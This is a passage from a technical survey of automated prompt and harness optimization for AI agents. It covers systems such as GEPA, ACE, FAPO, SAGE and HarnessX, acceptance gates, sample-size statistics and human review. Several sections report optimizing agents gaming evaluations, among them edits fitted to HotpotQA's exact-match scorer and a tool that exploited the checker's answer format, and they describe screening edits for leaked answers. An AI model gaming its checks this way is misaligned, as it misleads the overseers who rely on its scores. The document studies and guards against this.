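Later studies have compared GEPA with other systems that edit text or code. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) replaced GEPA's fixed loop with a single agent that decides which tasks to run, when to validate a prompt and when to go back to an earlier one. With the same number of calls to the task model, this system beat GEPA by 1.3 to 1.8 points on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, it scored 53.3% against GEPA's 42.2%. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam et al., 2026) reports that its system beat GEPA in 9 of 12 comparisons in which both changed only prompts.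 Both teams ran GEPA themselves while promoting their own systems, and neither repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning.

### ACE: adding entries without rewriting the rest

GEPA's third step replaces a whole prompt, so any detail the model leaves out of the new version is lost. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They tracked Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps notes for an agent, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday applications such as email. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

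The researchers call this *context collapse*. They also describe a slower form of loss, *brevity bias*, in which optimizers drift towards short, generic instructions. The collapse is a single case, so it doesn't show how often rewriting goes this badly. Before the collapse, the 18,282 tokens of notes had raised accuracy by only three points.

Their method, ACE, stores the prompt as a list of small entries. Each entry contains one item, such as a strategy or a common mistake, along with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. Three roles share the work:

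- The *Generator* attempts tasks and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
- The *Reflector* draws lessons from the successes and errors.
- The *Curator* turns those lessons into a few new or revised entries.

Ordinary code then merges these entries into the list. Because no language model rewrites the list, entries that an update doesn't mention stay the same. ACE also removes near-duplicates by comparing vectors that represent each entry's meaning, either after every update or only when the list outgrows the model's input limit.

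Zhang, Hu and colleagues report average gains over strong baselines of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so the gains didn't come from using a stronger model to improve a weaker one. On AppWorld, ACE could learn without being given the correct answers, by using the results of running the agent's code.

Merging by similarity can fail, however, when two rules have almost the same wording but different meanings. A similarity check might treat "Refunds are allowed within 30 days" and "Refunds are allowed within 14 days" as duplicates and delete either one. If it kept both, the model would have to choose between them. The shop needs both periods and a rule that says which order dates each one covers.

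### How much to read and how much to edit

Four systems from 2026 differ in how much of the record the post-mortem agent reads and how much of the harness it can change. STRACE (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*) cuts the record down before diagnosis and edits only instructions. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) keeps every record and lets the post-mortem agent rewrite the whole program around the model. AutoSaddler and FAPO fall between these two.

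| System | What the post-mortem agent reads | What it may edit | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRACE | A few representative failures, reduced to the steps that led to them | Instructions of the module at fault | 42.5% to 58.5% on VeruSAGE-Bench |
| FAPO | Training cases, with the output of every step | Prompts first, then settings and structure | Ahead of GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons |
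| AutoSaddler | A batch of successful and failed traces, plus the harness code | Prompts, tools and middleware | 53.0% to 62.0% on GAIA2 |
| Meta-Harness | Code, scores and traces of all earlier versions | The whole harness program | 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, on text classification |

STRACE first has a language model read the task agent's source code and draw a graph of which modules use one another's output and which decide what runs next. It then writes a small program that scans all the traces and calculates, for each module, how likely the task is to fail when that module reports an error. It groups the failures by these probabilities and by the order in which modules ran, and keeps a few examples from each group. Within each example, it follows the graph backwards from the visible failure, removes the steps that didn't contribute to it, and identifies the module where it began.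 Finally, it adds general guidelines to that module's instructions.

In the refund example, the graph could show that the answer depends on the selection rule even if the trace never mentions the rule, because the graph comes from the code. But STRACE changes only instructions for language models, and the rule is ordinary code, so STRACE could find the fault but not repair it.

Chang and colleagues' main result is a 16-point gain on VeruSAGE-Bench, a formal verification benchmark in which agents prove that software meets its specification. Experts had designed the starting agents, which makes the gain more impressive than the same gain over a bare prompt. Chang and colleagues also report that STRACE outperformed methods that used full or truncated traces.

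Meta-Harness keeps a folder with the code, scores and traces of every harness it has tried. The post-mortem agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches the folder with ordinary command-line tools and writes new harnesses. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the raw traces mattered. They gave the post-mortem agent different records on a text-classification problem and measured the accuracy of the harnesses it wrote:

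| Records available, besides the code | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries added almost nothing to the scores, probably because they omitted the details that explain a failure. This is consistent with STRACE, which removes some steps but leaves the rest unchanged. Meta-Harness's agent also reads selectively, choosing files as it goes.

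On its classification tasks, Meta-Harness used 11,400 tokens of added context, while ACE used 50,800. It beat ACE at predicting criminal charges (45% against 29%) and diseases (86.8% against 77.8%), but not at predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions (14% against 16%). *AutoSaddler* reports less favourable results, with Meta-Harness scoring 53.2% on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone, against 53.0% for the unedited agent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software projects, it scored 35.3%, two points below the unedited agent. A competitor adapted the method for these tests, so they are weaker evidence than an independent retest would be.

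AutoSaddler's own tests used separate groups of tasks for learning, selection and final measurement. For SWE-Bench Pro, it learned from tasks in one software project, chose among versions using tasks from two others, and was measured on tasks from three more. The score on those last three projects rose from 37.3% to 46.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score rose from 40% to 50%, but that test had only 40 tasks, so the gain is four tasks.

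The researchers also replaced AutoSaddler's detailed diagnosis, in which the agent explores the traces and the code, with a single request to a model. The GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 57.8%. But a second run of the complete system scored 58.6%, so much of the drop could come from chance variation between searches rather than from the simpler diagnosis.

FAPO's results show most clearly what a wider choice of edits can add. The system, by Kassianik and colleagues, also uses Claude Code. It starts with prompt edits and decides after each round whether better prompts could fix the main group of failures. It changes settings or the structure of the pipeline only if prompt edits seem insufficient and the developer permits it. A separate reviewer checks every proposal for rule violations and leaked test data.

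FAPO beat GEPA by an average of 14.1 points across all 18 comparisons. The average lead was 33.8 points in the six where FAPO also changed the structure, and works out to 4.3 points in the other 12. GEPA wasn't allowed to make structural changes, so most of the overall lead reflects FAPO's wider choice of edits, not better prompt writing.

On a fact-checking benchmark, for example, FAPO found that the pipeline retrieved too little evidence and extended retrieval from three rounds to four or five, which no change in prompt wording could have done. But structural changes also made the results erratic. On IFBench, Gemma 3-12B averaged 62.3% over three trials with a standard deviation of 28.8 points, because FAPO reached a structural fix in some trials but not in others.

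FAPO's prompt edits also show that an edit can closely fit the scoring rule. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, one edit told the model to keep its answers short. The score on the validation tasks rose from 39.2% to 65.7%, because the benchmark requires an exact match. A second edit told the model always to answer, and the score reached 70.3%. Always answering makes sense on a test that gives no credit for declining, but the same instruction could lead the shop's agent to invent a refund period when it can't find one.

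### Which edits go with gains and losses

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines individual edits instead of whole systems. Its main analysis covers 2,095 consecutive prompt revisions made by DSPy and the change in accuracy after each one. The revisions came from 11 benchmarks in five groups, including arithmetic, logic and tasks that require a fixed sequence of operations. GPT-4o rated every prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant text.

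The study is observational. Nobody assigned the edits at random, and an optimizer may add instructions precisely when a prompt is doing badly. To reduce this problem, Gong and Wen estimated *e*(*X*), the probability that a revision would increase a given feature, from the state *X* of the prompt beforehand, including its length and the model in use. If *p* is the overall share of revisions that increased the feature, those revisions receive the weight

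*p* / *e*(*X*),

and the others receive (1 − *p*) / (1 − *e*(*X*)). Unexpected revisions therefore count for more, which makes the two groups more alike in the respects that the researchers measured. The estimated association is the difference between the groups' weighted average changes in accuracy.

Of 60 combinations of feature and task group, 11 were statistically significant at the 5% level, where about three would be expected by chance. Two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, both on the sequential tasks. The change in accuracy was 6.0 points lower for revisions that added irrelevant or redundant text than for other revisions, and 6.2 points higher for revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning.

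The paper also claims more broadly that complex instructions are associated with lower scores on mathematics and multi-step questions, but the patterns behind this claim were not statistically significant after the correction. Models already answered 97% of the mathematics questions correctly, so revisions could lower that score far more than they could raise it. Optimizers also tend to change several features at once, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. The benchmarks contain short questions, not long runs with tools. The study gives a post-mortem agent reason to be suspicious of padding, but it doesn't show which edits work.

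### Three edits for one failure

Another invented case from the shop shows what makes a prompt edit too narrow or too broad. A customer with two open orders, one for a lamp and one for a kettle, writes, "Please cancel my order." She means the lamp, but the agent cancels the kettle, the more recent order. Its tools worked and it could see both orders, but it had no instruction about ambiguous requests, so the system prompt is a reasonable place for the fix.

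| Edit | Text | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow patch | "If a customer has ordered a lamp and a kettle, cancel the lamp." | Fixes this conversation and gets the opposite request wrong |
| Over-general rule | "Always ask the customer to confirm before using a tool." | Prevents the mistake, but interrupts every order lookup |
| Sound edit | "Before cancelling, check how many orders are open. If there are several and the customer hasn't said which one, list them and ask." | Covers similar cases and leaves other conversations alone |

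All three edits would pass a replay of the failed conversation. To tell them apart, the shop needs at least three more tests: a customer who wants to cancel the kettle, a customer with only one order, and a customer who just wants to know where a parcel is. The sound edit also states when it applies, so a later reader can judge whether it is still needed. If a wrong cancellation is costly, the shop could also make the cancellation tool reject any request without an order number that the customer has confirmed.

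Edits to code can also be too general. In a version of AutoSaddler without its checks on wider effects, the post-mortem agent added a tool for sending progress messages and changed the ordinary messaging tool to redirect the task agent to the new one. Because the task agent used the messaging tool constantly, the edit disrupted many unrelated tasks. The share of previously solved development tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%.

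Agentic Harness Engineering, a 2026 system for improving coding agents, attaches to each edit a prediction that developers can check. For the sound edit above, the prediction might be that wrong cancellations will fall among customers with several orders, while conversations with single-order customers stay the same length. If cancellations improve but those other conversations get longer, the edit has affected more than its writer intended. If nothing changes, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or the model may not be following the rule. Writing the prediction down beforehand makes either result harder to explain away.

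### How prompts grow long and contradictory

Prompts that gain a rule after each failure rarely lose any, because no failed run shows that an old rule has become useless. Deleting an old rule is also risky, because people may have forgotten which failure it was preventing. AutoSaddler's list of prompt edits reflects this pattern, since it includes adding and revising rules but has no separate category for removing them.

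Rules that were each sensible when written can contradict each other. Suppose customers complain about slow service, and a post-mortem agent adds, "Resolve the request in your first reply." A month later, after the kettle incident, it adds an instruction to ask which order the customer means. The two rules conflict on the next ambiguous request, and the model may follow either one. A post-mortem agent that sees only the latest failure might then add a third rule to emphasize the second, which makes the prompt longer without resolving the conflict.

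Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that a long, detailed prompt is not a problem in itself, since models can pick out what they need. Agrawal and colleagues found instead that better optimizers tended to produce shorter prompts. But many of the long prompts in their comparison were long because they contained complete worked examples, while ACE's entries are short pieces of advice, so the two claims are about different kinds of text.

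The content of the extra text probably matters more than its length. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. The resulting prompt still gave correct instructions for the task, but it also mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to copy the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Ordinary clutter will rarely do so much harm, since GEPA had searched for the most damaging text, but the case shows that irrelevant sentences can change how a model reads the relevant ones.

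A team deciding which rules to prune can start with ACE's counts of helpful and harmful uses, though a rule for rare emergencies may have a low count and still be worth keeping. A more direct test is to remove a rule and rerun the failures that led to it, along with a sample of other tasks. This requires the team to have stored each rule with the conversation that prompted it.

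## Deciding whether an edit is kept

Most post-mortem loops run the edited agent on a set of validation tasks and keep the edit if the average score is higher than before. *SkillOpt* (2026) applies this rule to edits of a "skill", a document of instructions that the agent reads before it starts. *SkillSpec* (2026) uses the same rule in its second phase, scoring each edit once and comparing the result with the stored score of the current version. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares several such systems, including one that also limits how many individual cases an edit may break and another, SkillX, that runs no performance test before saving an edit.

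Comparing averages is cheap and easy to automate, but it has two faults.

### Hidden regressions and lucky scores

Suppose the shop tests edits on 40 conversations, and its agent currently handles 28 of them correctly. Adding the line "The refund period is 14 days" fixes six conversations about recent orders and breaks five about orders from February. The score rises from 28 to 29, so the gate keeps the edit. The score doesn't show that five customers who used to get the right answer no longer do. Later edits start from the new version, so the five failures become part of the baseline.

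The second fault comes from noise. Suppose the agent solves each of the 40 tasks with a probability of 60%, and a post-mortem agent proposes ten edits that have no effect. Each edited version has a true success rate of 60%, but the highest of the ten scores will average about 72%. Reporting that score would overstate the version's success rate by about 12 points. Smith and Winkler described this bias in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*, which gets worse as more options are compared using noisy estimates.

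The harm depends on which scores the gate compares. If it reruns both versions each time, a useless edit in this example wins about 45% of the comparisons, so about nine of 20 would get through. If it stores the current version's score, as SkillSpec does, fewer than three would get through, because each lucky score becomes the one the next edit must beat. But these inflated scores also block edits that help. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) guards against one obvious form of the error by treating a higher score from a rerun of an identical file as random variation and not recording it as an improvement.

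*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often the common rule keeps useless edits. It tested three small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, using 40 validation problems that the gate reused in every round and 120 fresh problems to check the gate's decisions. No large improvement was available, yet the common rule kept an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the fresh problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points below where it started, while the largest had no net loss. These results come from a single author and are averages over three runs, with models far weaker than those in current agents. However, the mechanism doesn't depend on the model, because it requires only a noisy score and many attempts.

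### SAGE: counting wins against regressions

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a task-by-task comparison. Its gate runs the current and edited versions on the same validation tasks and ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. It then counts wins (*w*), the tasks only the edited version solves, and regressions (ℓ), the tasks only the current version solves. In the refund example, *w* is 6 and ℓ is 5.

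A developer may consider a regression worse than a missed improvement, so the gate gives each regression a weight λ of at least 1. Let *D* be the share of all possible tasks on which the two versions differ, and *q* the probability that such a task is a win. The edit's true weighted value is then

*G* = *D* × (*q* − λ(1 − *q*)) = *D* × ((1 + λ)*q* − λ).

This is positive only if *q*, the share of differing tasks that are wins, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That share must be more than half when λ = 1 and more than two thirds when λ = 2.

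The observed share of wins could exceed this threshold by luck, so the gate applies a one-sided binomial test. It assumes that *q* sits exactly at the threshold and calculates the probability of seeing at least *w* wins:

*p* = P(*X* ≥ *w*), where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *w* + ℓ trials and success probability λ/(1 + λ).

The gate keeps the edit if the weighted count *w* − λℓ is positive, *p* is below a chosen level α, and the share of previously solved tasks that the edit broke stays within a limit τ. Otherwise it keeps the current version. When λ, α and τ are all 1, the gate reduces to the common rule.

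| Wins | Regressions | λ | *p* | Decision at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Reject |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.36 | Reject |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | Keep |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 | Keep |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 | Keep |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | Reject |

For the fourth row, *p* is (1/2)⁸, and for the fifth it is (2/3)⁸. The common rule would keep all six edits.

The paper prints the tail as P(*X* > *w*), which must be a slip, because the paper also states that *p* is 1 when the two versions never differ, and that is true only of P(*X* ≥ *w*). A gate that used the printed formula would keep an edit with one win and no regressions, because the formula gives *p* = 0 in that case.

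Wang, Xia and colleagues compared the SAGE gate with the common rule in 20 settings, using five benchmarks with four models each. SkillOpt proposed the edits in every setting, and both gates had the same budget. Under the common rule, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks that the agent had been solving. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate ranged from 2.5% on household tasks to 42.8% on questions about office documents. SAGE had a lower rate in 19 settings and the same rate in the other, and its highest rate was 5.1%. Its final score was higher in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. The task-by-task comparison alone, without the statistical test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

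These results don't show how much of SAGE's lead came from choosing good edits and how much from rejecting bad ones. A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of zero, and Wang, Xia and colleagues don't report how many edits each gate kept or how the agents scored before any editing. Some of the regressions under the common rule may have been chance failures that an unedited agent would also have had.

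The test only works on tasks with a clear pass or fail, and it does not measure how large an improvement is. Its error rate applies to one edit at a time, so at α = 0.05, a run that tests 20 useless edits could have up to a 64% chance of keeping at least one, if the tests were independent.

PACE uses a related test that can stop early. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and works through the validation tasks. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, each regression halves it, and the gate keeps the edit if the stake reaches 20. For a useless edit, wins and regressions are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Eight wins in a row are enough to keep an edit, but if there is one regression, it needs ten wins.

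ZayxShawn tested PACE on agents whose prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction. PACE kept only the edit that removed this instruction, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the common rule, which also kept useless edits. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well in this experiment, because removing the instruction raised accuracy by more than 50 points. When the instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points, while the common rule gained all 18.

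### The cost of rejecting uncertain edits

A gate that demands strong evidence will reject many good edits. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analysed when an edit is safe to keep and what it costs to find out. They split an edit's effect into two parts. Let *L* be the improvement in the overall success rate that comes from failed tasks, *Z* the agent's failure rate, and δ the largest average change that the gate will tolerate on tasks the agent already solves. Even if all of that change is for the worse, the overall gain is at least

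*L* − (1 − *Z*)δ.

If the agent fails 20% of its tasks and δ is 5 points, the edit must fix enough previously failed tasks to add more than 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the overall pass rate. Allowing for measurement error in each quantity raises this requirement further.

If a gate subtracts the maximum loss it would tolerate from every edit's gain, it eventually stops approving edits as the agent approaches a perfect score. Fixing the remaining failures would then gain less than the gate subtracts, so it rejects even an edit that breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can get past this limit by subtracting the losses measured for the particular edit instead. Telling a good edit from a harmful one still takes more runs as the score rises. In the worst case they analyse, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the number of runs needed.

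Cai and colleagues illustrated the problem on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming. A model produced 288 edits, and the gate tested each on 48 validation tasks and kept two. The researchers then tested every valid edit on 56 further tasks, three times per task. Between 26% and 38.5% of these edits appeared to meet the gate's target, depending on how the model had generated them.

Those percentages don't show that the gate rejected a third of the real improvements, because the 90% interval around the highest figure runs from 13.5% to 64.6% and the target was loose. It required a five-point contribution from failed tasks but tolerated an average change of up to 50 points on solved ones, so an edit could meet it and still make the agent worse. There is clearer evidence that one rejected edit was an improvement, since further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on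 those tasks. On the 48 validation tasks, its estimated contribution from failed tasks had been 14.6 points, but the small sample left the lower confidence bound at 3.8, short of the required five.

Accepting this drawback makes sense if keeping a bad edit is worse than rejecting a good one. The shop can propose a rejected edit again next month and test it on more conversations. If it keeps a bad edit, customers get wrong answers until someone notices.

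### HarnessX: losses that a strict gate missed

Chen, Lu and colleagues tried a gate that sounds stricter than any statistical test, because it rejects an edit that breaks even one solved task. *HarnessX* (2026) describes their system, which builds a harness from small components that software can add, replace or remove separately. In each round, the task agent attempts every task twice, and a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. Claude Opus 4.6 then does four jobs:

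1. It condenses about ten million tokens of traces into roughly ten thousand.
2. It lists the failing tasks, the edits that the system has tried and the kinds it hasn't.
3. It writes candidate edits, each with a list of the tasks that it should fix or might break.
4. It reviews and ranks the candidates.

Ordinary code makes the final decision. It checks that the list of predictions is complete, that the new harness runs, and that no previously solved task now fails.

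Chen and colleagues tested three task-agent models on five benchmarks for up to 15 rounds. Success rates rose in 14 of the 15 model-benchmark combinations, and the average gain across all 15 was 14.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, which went from 53% to 97% on household tasks.

These figures compare the starting score with the highest score in any round, on the same tasks that the system used to write and test its edits. They therefore combine real improvement with the optimizer's curse and with overfitting to those tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and ran no test on held-out tasks. Scores also fell after the peak in several cases:

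| Tasks and task agent | Before | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 63.6% (round 3) | 50.9% (round 5) |
| Telecom customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 100% (round 4) | 80.7% (round 7) |
| GAIA, GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 73.8% (round 4) | 49.5% (round 15) |

In the first row, the gain is 18 points at the peak but only five two rounds later.

In the Telecom case, the system added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of rounds 2 to 6. The early reminders helped, but later ones conflicted with them, and the score slipped from 100% to 94.7%. In round 7, the reviewing model flagged that all five previous edits had been of the same kind, but it approved a sixth because its predictions about which tasks each edit would fix had mostly come true. The score then dropped 14 points, to 80.7%. It recovered by round 9, after the system replaced the reminders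 with a structural change.

Part of the explanation is that a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

When reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, failures triple from one attempt in ten to three in ten, but the two-attempt rate (the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds) falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. A decline of that size is easy to miss when it is spread over several edits. A further fall from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the two-attempt rate by 16 points, twice the first drop, so a steady decline can look like a sudden collapse. A customer who contacts the shop usually gets one attempt and would notice the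 decline from the start.

This explains the gradual decline better than the final drop. For a score to fall by 14 points in one round, many previously solved tasks must have failed both attempts, which the gate was supposed to catch. Chen and colleagues report that no single edit violated the rule, but they don't explain how the sixth reminder passed.

A rule that rejects any edit followed by a regression can be too strict as well as too lenient. Suppose an agent has solved 100 tasks, and each new attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. If the gate reruns each task twice without any edit, there is a 63% chance that at least one task fails both times. Applied literally, the rule would reject most harmless edits by chance.

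On GAIA, different questions needed conflicting instructions, so an edit that helped one group hurt another. Chen and colleagues therefore kept several variants of the harness. When an edit helps some tasks and harms others, the system creates a new variant instead of rejecting the edit. It sends each task to the variant with the best record on similar tasks, and the gate checks an edit only against the tasks assigned to the variant being edited. With GPT-5.4, the multi-variant system finished at 87.4%, its highest score of the run, and used 107.8 million tokens, compared with 143.7 million for the single harness. A simpler post-mortem agent, with one Claude session per round in place of the four jobs, reached 86.4% with the same variants. The variants therefore seem to matter more than how the system divides up the diagnosis.

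The 87.4% was still measured on the tasks used to develop the variants, and the system chooses a variant for each of those tasks based on that task's past results. A new task has no past results, so it goes to the variant with the best overall record and doesn't benefit from matching in the same way. To use this approach, the shop would need a rule that applies to any conversation, such as using one set of instructions for refunds and another for technical questions.

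### HarnessEvolve: screening for leaked answers and bloat

All of these gates use an edit's results to decide whether to keep it, but an edit can get good results for bad reasons. In round 10 of one GAIA run, HarnessX kept an edit that added a tool and raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%. The tool fixed retrieval for most of the newly solved tasks, but some passed only because the edit exploited regularities in the format that the checker expected. HarnessX found this in the traces a round later and restricted the tool.

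*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu et al., 2026) inspects the text of each edit before running it. Its post-mortem agent is particularly likely to leak answers into its edits because it works from the training tasks' solutions. The task agent first attempts each training task with the correct answer provided, and a model checks that the run reached the answer by legitimate steps. The post-mortem agent then compares a failed run with this reference run to find the first action where they differ.

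The inspection has two parts:

- For *leaked answers*, a model gives each edited file a score between 0 and 1 for how far it contains failed questions and their answers. The gate rejects the edit if any file scores above 0.8.
- For *prompt bloat*, it counts the worked examples that the edit adds and rejects the edit if any file gains more than five.

The post-mortem agent receives a reason for each rejected edit and has up to three chances to revise it. For the shop, the first check should catch a line such as "If Ms Kaya asks about her kettle, answer 14 days", which would pass a replay of her conversation but help no other customer. It might miss a rule that doesn't name her but is so narrow that it fits only her case. The second check limits how many examples each edit can add but not the total, so a prompt could still grow by five examples per edit.

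Edits that pass the inspection go to a performance gate, which compares the current and edited agents on the latest batch of 40 tasks and the two batches before it. The edited agent must do at least as well as the current one on the latest batch and lose no more than 2.5 percentage points, or one task, on either earlier batch. At the end of each pass through the training tasks, the system picks the saved version with the best score on a separate validation set. The reported results come from held-out tasks.

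Jiang and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9% on a private dataset of questions about telecommunications networks from Huawei, their employer. Accuracy was 80.1% without the inspection for leaks and bloat, and 57.8% without the reference runs. These results suggest that both help, but they come from one dataset and one model, and the team reports no range of variation. On three public benchmarks, the method beat the best competing method by 1.8 to 2.9 points.

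The performance gate is weak by itself. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of solving each task and each comparison uses fresh runs. An edit that changes nothing would then pass about 22% of the time, and an edit that raises the true rate to 65% would pass only about 45% of the time. The final choice on the validation set can discard some of the useless edits that passed, but it can't recover good edits that the gate rejected.

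### How many tasks and repeats a gate needs

Scores vary a lot between runs even when nothing changes. *AutoSaddler* ran three finished harnesses from competing methods on 112 assistant tasks, three times each, and the scores had standard deviations between 2.2 and 5.2 points. The difference between two single evaluations would then have a standard deviation between 3.1 and 7.4 points. *HarnessX* gives a margin of ±8.5 points for a score based on 103 tasks. A gain of five points in one comparison is therefore weak evidence that an edit helped.

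Suppose a team wants to detect a true gain of five points, from 60% to 65%. It will accept a 5% chance of keeping a useless edit and wants an 80% chance of keeping this one. If it tests the two versions on different tasks, standard formulas call for about 1,160 tasks per version. Using the same tasks for both needs fewer, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. The approximate number is

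*n* = 6.18 × (*s*² + 2*v*/*r*) / *g*²,

where *g* is the gain, 0.05 here, and *r* is the number of times each version attempts each task. The term *v* is the average variance between repeated attempts at the same task, and *s*² is the variance of the edit's true effect from task to task. The factor 6.18 comes from the two chosen error rates.

For illustration, let *v* be 0.10, its value if 40% of the tasks succeed half the time and each of the others always gives the same result. Let *s*² be 0.0225, its value if the edit raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on a tenth of the tasks and has no effect on the rest.

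| Attempts per task and version | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 220 | 1,320 |
| 5 | 155 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 105 | 2,100 |

Repeats help a team that has few tasks, but a run on a new task is more useful than a repeat. Even with unlimited repeats, this example would need about 55 tasks, because a smaller set might by chance include too few tasks that the edit affects.

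The gates described above use far fewer tasks than the table shows. PACE used 40 validation tasks, Cai and colleagues used 48, and HarnessEvolve compares batches of 40. With one attempt per task, a test at the 5% level would detect the five-point gain roughly one time in six with 40 tasks, and a little more than one time in four with 100. The exact test in SAGE is even more conservative when the two versions differ on few tasks. To keep the overall risk of error at 5% across 20 planned edits, a team would need more than twice as many tasks as the table shows.

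A team can test an edit on fewer conversations by choosing ones the edit should affect. If the shop's agent gives the wrong refund period for every April order and a new selection rule fixes them all, five such conversations are enough, because five wins and no regressions give *p* = 0.03. Checking for side effects takes more runs. If the new rule broke 5% of the conversations the agent had been handling correctly, the shop would have to rerun 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It would then have to repeat any conversation that failed, with both the old rule and the new one, to find out whether the edit caused the failure.

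## What human reviewers are shown and what they can catch

An acceptance gate measures only what its test tasks cover, so many teams ask a person to read edits before they go live. The reader may notice problems that no test covers, and someone has to be accountable for what the agent tells customers.

### What reaches the reviewer

A complete review request has five parts: the *diff* (a comparison of the old and new text), the failing traces that prompted the edit, the cause the post-mortem agent inferred from them, any test results, and a way to restore the old version.

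Pydantic's *Your traces already know how to fix your prompt* describes an optimizer in Logfire, a monitoring service. The optimizer reads traces of up to a hundred of an agent's conversations from the last five days, gives failures the most weight, and proposes an edit to the prompt. Every claim in the proposal must cite specific traces, and a validator makes the model try again if the proposal cites none. The reviewer sees the diff beside quotations from the traces and can open each run. The prompt doesn't change until the reviewer accepts the edit, and a reviewer who disagrees can object in plain English and have the optimizer run again.

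The optimizer also limits how much there is to review. Each run may propose at most one change to reduce errors and one to improve quality. The optimizer may write "always" or "never" only if the evidence is frequent and strong. Otherwise it has to use milder words such as "prefer". If a broken tool or an unreliable outside service caused the failure, it leaves the prompt alone and produces a separate "fix this elsewhere" card. The refund failure would call for such a card.

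Pydantic's example is an agent that summarizes documents and gets about one legal document in twenty wrong. The proposed edit would require it to cite the clause number for every claim about a contract. Seven traces support the edit, and in each, the summary included a term that wasn't in the contract. A reviewer can open all seven and confirm that the failures happened. But the rule will also apply to contracts the agent already summarized correctly, and the traces don't show how it will affect those. Pydantic relies mainly on small edits and gradual release to limit any damage.

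Langfuse, another company that sells monitoring tools, has a workflow that starts with human judgement. Lotte (2026), in *Using Agent Skills to Automatically Improve your Prompts*, demonstrates it on a chatbot that searches old discussions for reports of a user's problem. Lotte tried about ten inputs, then labelled eight of the resulting traces with a failure category and a comment. Claude read the comments, identified six gaps in the prompt and proposed a new version, which it published after Lotte approved it. After about three rounds, the chatbot gave consistently good results on this small set. Lotte leaves regression tests for a later stage. Langfuse (2026) used a similar loop to improve a digest of user requests, over nine rounds of about ten minutes each.

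Someone who wrote the comments can easily tell whether an edit responds to them, while a Logfire reviewer may be seeing the failures for the first time. But Lotte used the same few conversations to find the problems and judge the result. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither measures whether human review improves the edits that go live.

Neither example gives the reviewer a list of the tasks that the edit fixed and broke. *SAGE*'s gate computes these counts, and *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) turns them into an "effect report", but gives it to the optimizer rather than a person. In a small exploratory test on a legal classification task, an average of 3.1 examples per round changed between right and wrong with the report, compared with 5.2 without it. This suggests that the report made edits less disruptive, but not necessarily better. A human reviewer could use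 the same list.

### Why a prompt is harder to review than code

System prompts have no equivalent of the compiler or first test that usually reports an error when a programmer misspells a function's name. A model given two contradictory rules still produces fluent answers, and the contradiction appears only when a conversation triggers both.

The effects of a prompt edit are also harder to contain, because a new line about refunds is still in the prompt when a customer asks about a delivery. It will usually make no difference, but a reviewer can't tell from the diff when it will. That also depends on the model, so experience with last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

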